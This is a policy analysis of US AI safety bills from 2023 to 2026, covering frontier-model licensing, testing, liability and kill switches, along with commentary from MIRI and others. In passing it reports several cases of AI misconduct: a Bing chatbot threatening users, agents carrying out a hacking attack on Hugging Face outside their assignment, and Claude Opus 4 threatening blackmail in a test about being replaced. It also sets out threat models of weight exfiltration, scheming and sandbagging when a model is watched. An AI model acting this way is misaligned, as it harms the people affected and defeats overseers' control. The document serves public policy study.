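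The argument's premise is that developers understand little about the inside of their models, including any goals a model may have picked up in training. This makes it hard to predict what a model will do in a new situation. MIRI's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft had neither intended nor expected it to. The harm was minor, which MIRI attributed to the limits of the technology. A more capable system that acts on its own could do much more damage by misbehaving in the same way.

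MIRI also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic already recognised this danger in their own safety policies, which called it model autonomy. Its examples from those policies included a model launching a cyberattack to get more resources, copying its own weights elsewhere, or manipulating its human operators. Both companies' commitments to test for such behaviour were voluntary.

MIRI's first recommendation was therefore to require developers to test for autonomy risks. It wanted testing to begin during development, because a dangerous system could do harm in training or internal use, before customers had access. It also wanted the framework's cybersecurity standards to cover attempts by a model to escape, as well as theft. MIRI thought ordinary protection against theft would probably help at first, but that the standards should anticipate the risk of escape because stronger protections take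 a long time to build.

MIRI admitted that how to carry out such tests was a harder question. A misuse test can concentrate on the most dangerous actions experts can think of, whereas an autonomy test has to establish everything the model can do. For both kinds of test, researchers lack a good way to know whether they have drawn out a model's full abilities.

One defence of the senators' narrower scope is that a regulator would find it hard to justify refusing a licence if nobody agreed on what a passing result looks like. MIRI itself warned that weak implementation could give "an illusion of safety". But the difficulty of judging results is a better argument against making a licence depend on an autonomy test than against requiring any test at all. Congress could have required developers to run the best available tests and report the results, while it funded research on better ones. The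 attack on Hugging Face has since strengthened MIRI's case for oversight before release, although it doesn't settle whether MIRI is right about the risk to humanity's existence.

One of MIRI's three further criticisms was that the fixed compute threshold would become outdated. It cited research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁵, in two years. A model as capable as the first ones covered could then fall outside the rules. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the number quickly, and ideally to replace it with a threshold based on capabilities, though it acknowledged that a developer can't know a model's capabilities until training is over.

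It also doubted the safeguards that a licence would depend on. Developers often use fine-tuning, an extra round of training, to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this quickly and cheaply with more fine-tuning. A regulator should therefore treat a model with public weights as if it had no such training. MIRI also wanted outside auditors to examine the models and the companies' security, because laboratories "should not be responsible for grading their own homework".

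### Competition and open models

Opponents of licensing had raised many of their other concerns before the framework appeared. Licensing AI came up at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued that a licence to build AI products would slow innovation, impose heavy compliance costs and help China catch up. The group, which campaigns for free markets, feared that established companies would welcome these costs because their smaller competitors could not afford them.

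The framework partly avoids this objection. It would require a license to release a model but not to build one. The threshold also excludes nearly all small firms, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably afford an evaluation. But smaller developers would come under the rules if the regulator lowered the threshold, as MIRI wanted. A long evaluation would also hurt a company with one model more than one already selling several.

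Jon Clay of the cybersecurity firm Trend Micro told PYMNTS that the United States should not hold back its own development while other countries moved ahead. But he accepted government limits on technology that poses "a material threat to humanity" or to critical infrastructure, which are close to the limits the senators were trying to write. The senators had said in their letter that any law must keep the American industry ahead of foreign rivals and must not bar new entrants.

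The dispute over open models is more difficult. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, argued in a written statement to the Senate that flaws in a closed system can stay hidden for a long time, whereas many people inspect an open system and quickly find and fix its flaws. He also warned that burdensome rules could let a few large companies dictate the future of AI. His statement was not about this framework, but it does apply to it.

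His first argument works well for ordinary software, where a published fix protects everyone who installs it. It is weaker for a model that can help make a weapon, because someone who wants that help will keep the old copy. Casado also claimed that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how models reason, but MIRI told the senators that developers still understood little about how their models work internally.

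MIRI (2024) told a federal agency that the open models of the time probably posed no catastrophic risk, mainly because they were not capable enough. It wanted developers to publish the weights of future models only if they could be confident that this would not cause catastrophic harm. The framework's tiers could accommodate this principle and some of Casado's concerns, since a low-risk model could still get a licence for open release. But the tiers would put the burden of proof on the developer. If users can strip out the safeguards, the developer of an open model could meet that burden only by showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

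### The December bill

On 19 December 2024 Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as cosponsors. Moran said that feedback from the technology industry, government and others had gone into it, in the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The text, in U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), differs from the framework as follows:

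| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations; general-purpose or intended for a dangerous field | Much the same, if accessible to users in the United States |
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight body | No such notice, but owners report large data centres |
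| Before release | Evaluation and a tiered licence | Developer's own evaluation, then a possible government review |
| Without a government decision | No release | No ban on release |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | None given | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day |

The biggest change was that the bill replaced a licence with a veto. Instead of waiting for approval, as the framework would have required, the company in the example would run an evaluation designed by the new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and send in the results. The sponsors called this a "take-home test". The head of the office, an under secretary of commerce, could then review the model within 90 days and prohibit its release if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. The sponsors promised a "presumption of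 approval" in their announcement. The bill doesn't use that phrase, but it has much the same effect, because it forbids a company to release a model only if the under secretary has prohibited it. It doesn't explicitly require the company to wait for a review to finish, and leaves the timing to later regulations.

If the under secretary prohibited the release, the company could ask for a second review and then appeal to the secretary of commerce. With no gaps between them, the two reviews and the appeal could take up to 280 days, counting 90 days for each and five days to announce the result of each review. The bill dropped the tiers, so it gives the office no express power to approve a model for vetted customers only.

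The office would combine two of the options from April. It would be part of the Commerce Department but would have to coordinate with eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, each of which would lend it at least one employee for at least a year. Its head would need national security experience and Senate confirmation. The bill authorised $50 million, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

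Some of the April duties became narrower. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to identify only their foreign customers. Data centre owners would have to report a site only if its theoretical capacity reached 10²⁰ operations a second. A site with 50,000 chips, each theoretically capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would be at half that threshold. If the chips sustained 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the site could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The company would not have to give notice before training either, so the office might learn of the model only when the company was ready to release it.

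The definition of a covered model is also flawed because it requires the model to be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this excludes a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, although the bill's main duties apply before release. A court would probably try to interpret the definition so that those duties have some effect, but the sponsors should have fixed the wording.

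On loss of control, the bill moved further from what MIRI had asked for. It would have barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Even the cyber test assumed a human attacker, since it compared the model's abilities with what a person could do without the model. The tests would probably still have revealed strong hacking skills, which also matter for loss of control, but not whether the model would tend to use them unprompted. Otherwise, loss of control could have come up only in the office's studies of new risks, the first due three years after enactment.

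MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the bill in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment. The bill's text supports only the claim about misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* more defensibly called the bill the first in Congress to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI.

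The sponsors didn't take up MIRI's other main requests either. The developer would run its own evaluation, and a government review of the results was optional. The Commerce Department could recommend a new compute threshold to Congress every two years but could not change it. At the rate of progress that MIRI cited, the original threshold would be eight times too high by the first recommendation, and Congress would still have to pass another law to lower it.

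### After Romney's retirement

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a tracker from the American Institute of Physics, records only the bill's introduction. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after its introduction. Romney, who had not run for re-election, retired the same day. With so little time left, the sponsors can't have expected a vote, and Romney described the bill as a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration.

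Later in January President Trump revoked the executive order that had given the senators their threshold and their idea of reporting on hardware. The senators had asked for a "permanent framework", and the revocation showed why a statute would have mattered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasts the mood of 2023, when OpenAI openly supported licensing, with the federal government's later opposition to state regulation of frontier AI.

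By the summer of 2026 something like licensing had returned without a new law. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier developers but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is liberal and critical of the administration, and outsiders can't easily check its argument without the framework's text. If the argument is right, companies face a form of licensing without the published deadlines and appeals that the December bill would have given them.

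The senators' focus on weapons has also lasted. In September 2026 Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill about AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats, under which developers would test their models with government experts. According to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, hoped the bill would gain traction.

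None of Reed, Moran or King appears to have reintroduced the 2024 bill. Reed has the clearest record since then, through his 2026 defence bill with Chris Coons. Its requirement that operators be able to shut down a weapon system goes further on loss of control than the 2024 proposals, but does not apply to the commercial models they would have covered.

King and Moran have been much less visible on frontier AI since 2024. King, who caucuses with the Democrats, chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on strategic forces when he signed the letter, and he could lead a subcommittee again in January 2027 if Democrats win the Senate. Moran would then be in the minority, but a new version of the bill would need Republican votes in the Senate, and he sponsored an earlier version.

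## The Hawley and Blumenthal bill for federal testing of advanced AI

Seven months before Romney and his colleagues published their framework, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had also proposed licensing AI developers. They too settled for a milder proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which they introduced in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass. Besides misuse, the testers would look for loss of control and deception, which neither of the 2024 proposals required. The Senate has never voted on the bill.

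### The 2023 hearings and framework

Hawley and Blumenthal disagree on many issues, but both were state attorneys general before joining the Senate, and Hawley used that office to investigate Google and Facebook. In 2023 they led the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law, Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as its senior Republican, and held a series of hearings on AI.

At the first hearing, in May, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. Hawley doubted this would work, saying that agencies tend to fall under the influence of the companies they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue when AI harmed them. The July hearing dealt more directly with extreme risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological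 attack. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a mandatory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

The framework that the two senators published on 8 September 2023 proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test their models before release and report adverse incidents. People could sue AI companies over harm, and the companies could not use as a defence Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. On 12 September, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the subcommittee that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was science fiction.

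The framework never became a bill. Senator Hawley's office later described it as a set of guardrails to protect consumers, which is accurate for most of it (*Hawley Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*). Extreme risk is one of several complaints the senators have about large technology companies, and they have since worked together mainly on consumer protection. Their July 2025 bill would let people sue companies that trained AI on their creative work or personal data without consent. Blumenthal was also one of the first cosponsors of Hawley's GUARD Act on chatbots and children (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*). In February 2026 they proposed making data centres find power outside the electricity grid (Davidson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources*).

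### Which companies S. 2938 covers

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Romney's bill used the same threshold, but only for general-purpose models and those intended for dangerous fields. S. 2938 would also cover a weather model trained with that much computation.

The definition doesn't limit the computing count to initial training, so it arguably includes later rounds such as fine-tuning. It leaves out the computing a finished model uses to produce an answer. The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing any other law.

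A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company is covered as soon as it takes steps to begin the training run. Suppose a hospital group retrains an above-threshold open model on medical records. If that is a substantial modification, the group has the same duties as the company that built the model. The bill doesn't explain how much modification is substantial. The sponsors should settle this, because thousands of businesses adapt other companies' models.

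### Taking part without having to pass

Each covered developer must participate in the programme and hand over what the Energy Secretary requests. This may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

Under the bill, nobody would be allowed to deploy a covered system without complying. Deploying a system means giving someone other than the developer access to it, whether by selling it or by publishing it for download.

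The bill has no safety criteria. The department would test the model, estimate how likely it was to cause various kinds of incident, and give the company a report. A company that had cooperated fully could then release the model immediately, even if the tests had shown that it was prone to deceive its operators. Some early coverage made the bill sound like an approval system, including Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, which described a ban on release until a model meets the bill's safety criteria.

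The bill does not define "participate", so it is unclear whether a company could release a system before testing is finished. On a narrow reading, a company participates by enrolling and supplying what the department requests, while a wider reading also requires the tests to be finished. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, so on the wider reading the department could delay a release by working slowly. The narrow reading seems more natural, since the programme's task is to "offer" testing, but a cautious company would probably wait until the tests were done.

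The deployment ban doesn't apply to a system that stays inside the company, such as one still under test. If the models behind the Hugging Face attack exceeded the threshold, the department could already have demanded them and tested them for such behaviour. But the bill would not have required OpenAI to secure its test environment, report the attack or stop the agents. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told senators in September 2026 that Congress should require embedded evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). S. 2938 would need an amendment to require them.

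### The cost of 30 days' non-compliance

A developer that breaks either rule must pay a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". Take the company in the earlier example, which spent about $417 million training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose it releases the model without taking part in the programme and holds out for 30 days. It owes at least:

30 days × $1 million a day = $30 million.

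This is about 7 per cent of the cost of training. At the minimum rate, the company would have to hold out for 417 days before the fines matched that cost. A rich company might decide to pay, but this would be risky because the bill sets no maximum. The company has also broken two rules by refusing to participate and then deploying anyway. If a court fined it separately for each, the minimum would double to $60 million. The bill's wording favours the lower figure, because it imposes the fine on anyone who violates one subsection "or" the other.

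A company that refused to hand over its training data would also owe $30 million, even if it had released nothing. Romney's bill capped fines at $1 million a day but also allowed prison terms for offenders. Hawley and Blumenthal included no prison terms and didn't specify which agency would enforce the fines.

The bill's duties would begin on the day of enactment, because it gives no later date, but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Until the programme opened, no company could participate, and on a literal reading none could release a covered model. A court would probably excuse a company that released one anyway. Adding a sentence to delay the duties until the programme opened would fix the problem.

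### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

The department would have to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including attempted ones. The term covers loss of control, scheming, weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

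- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals different from the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item requires harm. If an operator tells a chatbot to answer in English and it answers in French, the bill would class this as loss of control because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions. Bengio and colleagues' definition is much narrower, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack falls between these extremes and clearly meets the bill's definition, since the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

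The definition's breadth does little harm in a bill about collecting data, because testers looking for early signs of trouble should record small deviations as well as large ones. But if Congress copied the definition into a later licensing law and refused licences to models that met it, hardly any model could get a licence.

Scheming is "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators", including hiding its true capabilities and objectives and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. If a model could break into a protected network but deliberately failed when it recognised that a government tester was watching, the department's report would understate the danger. The bill calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, which may mean tests that a model can't recognise as tests.

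To count as artificial superintelligence, an AI system must have three characteristics or be easy to modify so that it has them. It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. And it can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

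The second characteristic is nearly identical to the definition of artificial general intelligence in the bill that Mike Rounds had introduced two months earlier. A system no better than people at most tasks could therefore be superintelligent under S. 2938 if it also had the other two characteristics. The third includes both "potentially" and "plausibly", which would give evaluators a lot of discretion. The definition matters because the Energy Department would have to plan for such a system, though the bill wouldn't forbid anyone to build one.

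### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. It would have to propose standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, and outline automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also have to assess whether the tested systems might exceed human oversight or pose existential risks. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

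In their 2023 framework, Hawley and Blumenthal had asked for a licensing body. In the bill, they instead wanted the department to gather evidence first and then recommend what form of licensing, if any, the evidence supported. If Congress had enacted the bill on the day they introduced it, 29 September 2025, the first recommendation would have been due on 24 September 2026, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

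The most far-reaching option concerns superintelligence. If it "seems likely to arise", the department must have options for preventing or managing its development, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". In practice, officials would draft proposals for the government to take over AI companies or projects, but they could not carry them out unless Congress passed another law. The Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners.

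The sponsors' launch statements in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* mention national security, civil liberties and labour protections but not the nationalisation clause. One argument for the clause is that a government facing a system it considered dangerous would do better with a plan it had already examined than with an improvised one. But public ownership wouldn't make such a system easier to control, and it would put officials in charge of it, which is odd for a bill concerned with civil liberties.

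### Would testing delay American companies?

When the bill was launched, the White House was already warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, Axios reported. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed competition with China at the September 2026 hearing. A testing queue could slow developers down. For example, a team that needed six weeks for each model could test about eight a year. If developers submitted twelve, the last would wait for months unless the department hired a second team. The bill provides no new money for this, whereas Romney's bill authorised $50 million.

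The sponsors can reply that the bill requires companies to participate in testing but doesn't make them wait for the results. The bill also covers foreign developers, so a Chinese company offering a large enough model to American customers would have the same duties, though the United States might struggle to collect the fines. The objection is stronger for sales outside the United States, because American companies would have to comply before selling abroad and their Chinese rivals would not. A fixed period for testing, after which a cooperating company could release its model, would answer most of the objection.

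Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. The description is right, because a legal condition on releasing a product is regulation even if it contains no safety standard. The prediction is less certain. The department would have to recommend options for regulation, but Congress could ignore them, as it has ignored many reports, and let the programme expire.

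Some supporters of regulation later asked for more than the bill offers. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised it in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* as "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails". A year later, ARI and many others sent Senate leaders a letter asking for independent, mandatory evaluations and binding government safety standards (ARI, 2026). S. 2938 would provide the evaluations but not the standards. It would also leave state AI laws alone, as the signatories wanted.

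### Government copies of the weights

If the department asked for the weights of every covered model, it would hold copies of the industry's most valuable files, and a foreign intelligence service could steal them from one place instead of from several companies. The bill contains no rules on where the department may keep the weights, who may see them or when it must delete them.

The department has long experience of keeping nuclear secrets, but in July 2025 hackers breached its National Nuclear Security Administration through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The department said the attack affected very few systems.

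A better reply is that the department wouldn't need to take copies of a model's weights. The bill allows it to request them but doesn't require it to, so evaluators could test the model on the developer's computers. This would reduce the risk of theft, but the company would control the test environment and could watch the testers. For the most sensitive tests, such as those using classified information about nuclear weapons, the department might still want a copy. The sponsors could limit copies to those cases and write security rules for them into the bill.

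### Is the Energy Department the right tester?

The case for having the Department of Energy run the testing is much the same as when Romney's group listed the department among four options. The department's nuclear security agency had also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting.

But the Commerce Department already had a centre for AI testing, which had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Duplicating it would take time, and evaluators with the right skills are scarce. The Energy Department and classified tests are also odd choices for measuring damage to labour markets and civil liberties. The department's independence is a problem too, because the leading developers are partners in the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI that President Trump put the department in charge of in November 2025.

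The bill only partly addresses these concerns. It calls for independent outside assessments where feasible, and the Secretary's plan could recommend moving the work to a new office or agency. The department looks like a reasonable choice for weapons and cyber risks, but the remaining risks on the list would be better left to others.

### The letter and the OpenAI inquiry

In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal cited that summer's disclosures when they asked congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc that agents could cause, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

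Ten House members from both parties criticised AI companies' own testing in a letter. They noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack on Hugging Face for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The delay is a strong reason to require outside testing, but a stronger reason to require companies to monitor their models and report incidents, which S. 2938 does not do.

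The two senators didn't get the vote they wanted. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the election. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. An attempt to pass a different AI bill in the Senate failed the same month.

Hawley had already opened an investigation as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management. On 10 September he wrote to Altman asking for details of the Hugging Face attack and other cases of models "going rogue", according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report.

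Hawley then held a hearing on 30 September. He invited Altman, who declined to attend. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Blumenthal used the hearing to press for S. 2938. He also dismissed the safety commitments that AI companies had signed at the White House the day before, which Trump had called "morally binding". Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Blumenthal said companies could simply stop being morally bound. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

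### The AI Agent Accountability Act

At the hearing, Hawley said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported. He was more interested in who would pay for the damage, and he objected to companies that described their products as out of control while avoiding responsibility. He also rejected any antitrust exemption for AI companies and any role for them in writing the rules. He had similar concerns in 2023.

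The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply that law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offenders.

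Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. That could make it hard to prosecute OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack, which nobody at the company intended. Under the new bill, prosecutors could argue that OpenAI had every reason to know what its agents could do, because it was testing their hacking ability. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents was a reasonable safeguard.

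OpenAI might win that argument. Krishnan described Hawley as seeking strict liability, under which a company pays for harm no matter how careful it was, but Hawley's bill depends on recklessness and on what was reasonable. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. That would spare courts from deciding how secure a test environment should be, but it would also punish careful companies for accidents.

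Liability works better for harms like a crashed hospital network than for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for mass deaths and a prosecution would come too late to prevent them. Murphy argues that the bill would act as a deterrent, forcing the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". That threat might work on executives who believe their own models are dangerous, but less well on those who don't. The bill also covers only hacking, so it might not apply to an agent that copied itself to computers its developer had lawfully rented.

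The two bills would work better together. If the Energy Department told a developer in writing that its model could break into protected networks, the developer could hardly claim later that it had no reason to know. Without mandatory testing, a company might prefer not to test its model thoroughly.

Companies are also trying to decide by contract who pays. One major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's analysis, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a clause may shift the cost of a lawsuit to the customer, but it can't protect the provider from prosecution. The bill was still a proposal when the firm published its analysis on 9 November.

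### Where S. 2938 stands

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the second cosponsor of S. 2938 in March 2026, after Blumenthal. She sits on the Commerce Committee, which has the bill, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her influence might get it considered, though the industry's opposition could stop it. Blackburn takes loss of control seriously. In a September article, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026), she cited the Hugging Face attack and a researcher's warning that AI could escape human control. She also complained about chatbots and children, copyright and electricity bills, and regretted that Congress had not already enacted "light-touch rules" for the internet.

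In June 2026 Blackburn was still the only cosponsor among the Commerce Committee's 28 members, and the bill's only recorded action was its referral, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. There is no sign that the committee took it up later in the year. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on Commerce, but both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which unanimously approved Hawley's chatbot bill in April, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The chatbot bill's subject was easier for both parties, but Hawley's seat on the committee also helped.

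S. 2938 will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would face a more favourable Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats. They will therefore need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill, and Hawley is an obvious one to ask.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would ordinarily become its chair. Her AI framework would require developers to report loss of control over agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Ted Cruz, the outgoing chair, told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A Democrat will replace Hawley as chair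 of his subcommittee and decide whether the inquiry into OpenAI continues.

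## The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could warn a company that its model was likely to escape human control, but could not order a shutdown. Lieu and Moran presented their bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, but the bill probably would not have applied to that attack.

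### How Lieu and Moran came to the subject

Lieu majored in computer science, and by 2026 he had been writing AI bills for more than three years, starting with the one on nuclear launch. In the previous Congress he was co-chair of a bipartisan 24-member House task force on AI chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In April 2026 the two introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which would combine more than 20 earlier proposals. Lieu also cosponsors Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Neither bill had received a markup by late November.

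Moran sits on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. On 25 June 2025, a year before he and Lieu introduced their bill, he attended a committee hearing that included testimony about loss of control. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), begins with the Republican chair, John Moolenaar, comparing AI to the space race. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, then played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said that nobody, American or Chinese, should release AI until "we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

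Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial and military advantage and the other to superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test for loss of control and weaponisation, much like the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed three months later. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the risk.

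Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment with his company's model Claude Opus 4. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that the set-up was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in the real world, though models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, warned instead that the United States could lose to China by slowing down out of fear.

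At the hearing, Beall showed Republicans on the committee how they could worry about loss of control without giving up on the race with China, by calling for deregulation and faster military adoption in the same statement. Moran attended, though his attendance doesn't show what persuaded him. He took a similar position a year later in the launch announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said, but stewardship meant making sure that humans could still control it. Beall's group endorsed the bill.

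### The two coverage tests

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier compute-threshold example would qualify. The bill doesn't specify whether to use prices at the time of development or current prices. If current prices apply, the law could stop covering a model as computing became cheaper, even though the model was no less dangerous.

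As a remedy, the bill would require the homeland security secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to update the definitions of covered systems and covered companies within 90 days of enactment, and then every year. MIRI wanted this kind of flexibility in 2024, and neither Romney's bill nor S. 2938 provides it. But a secretary who disliked the law could narrow the definitions until they covered almost nobody.

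To meet the second test, a company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

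Those two quoted words could affect when the law covers a new model. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. If the test counts each model separately, the model earned nothing in 2026, so the company has no duties for it until January 2028. The company may have replaced the model by then. If the test instead counts revenue from all of the company's covered systems, sales of older models could bring the new one under the law on its first day. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, and the sponsors should write it into the text.

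The bill may also miss developers that publish a model's weights without hosting the model, since a download is not obviously similar to a hosted service. It could, however, cover a software company that earns $500 million from a product built on another company's model. The software company could switch off its product, but only the model's developer could switch off the model.

### What a covered company would have to do

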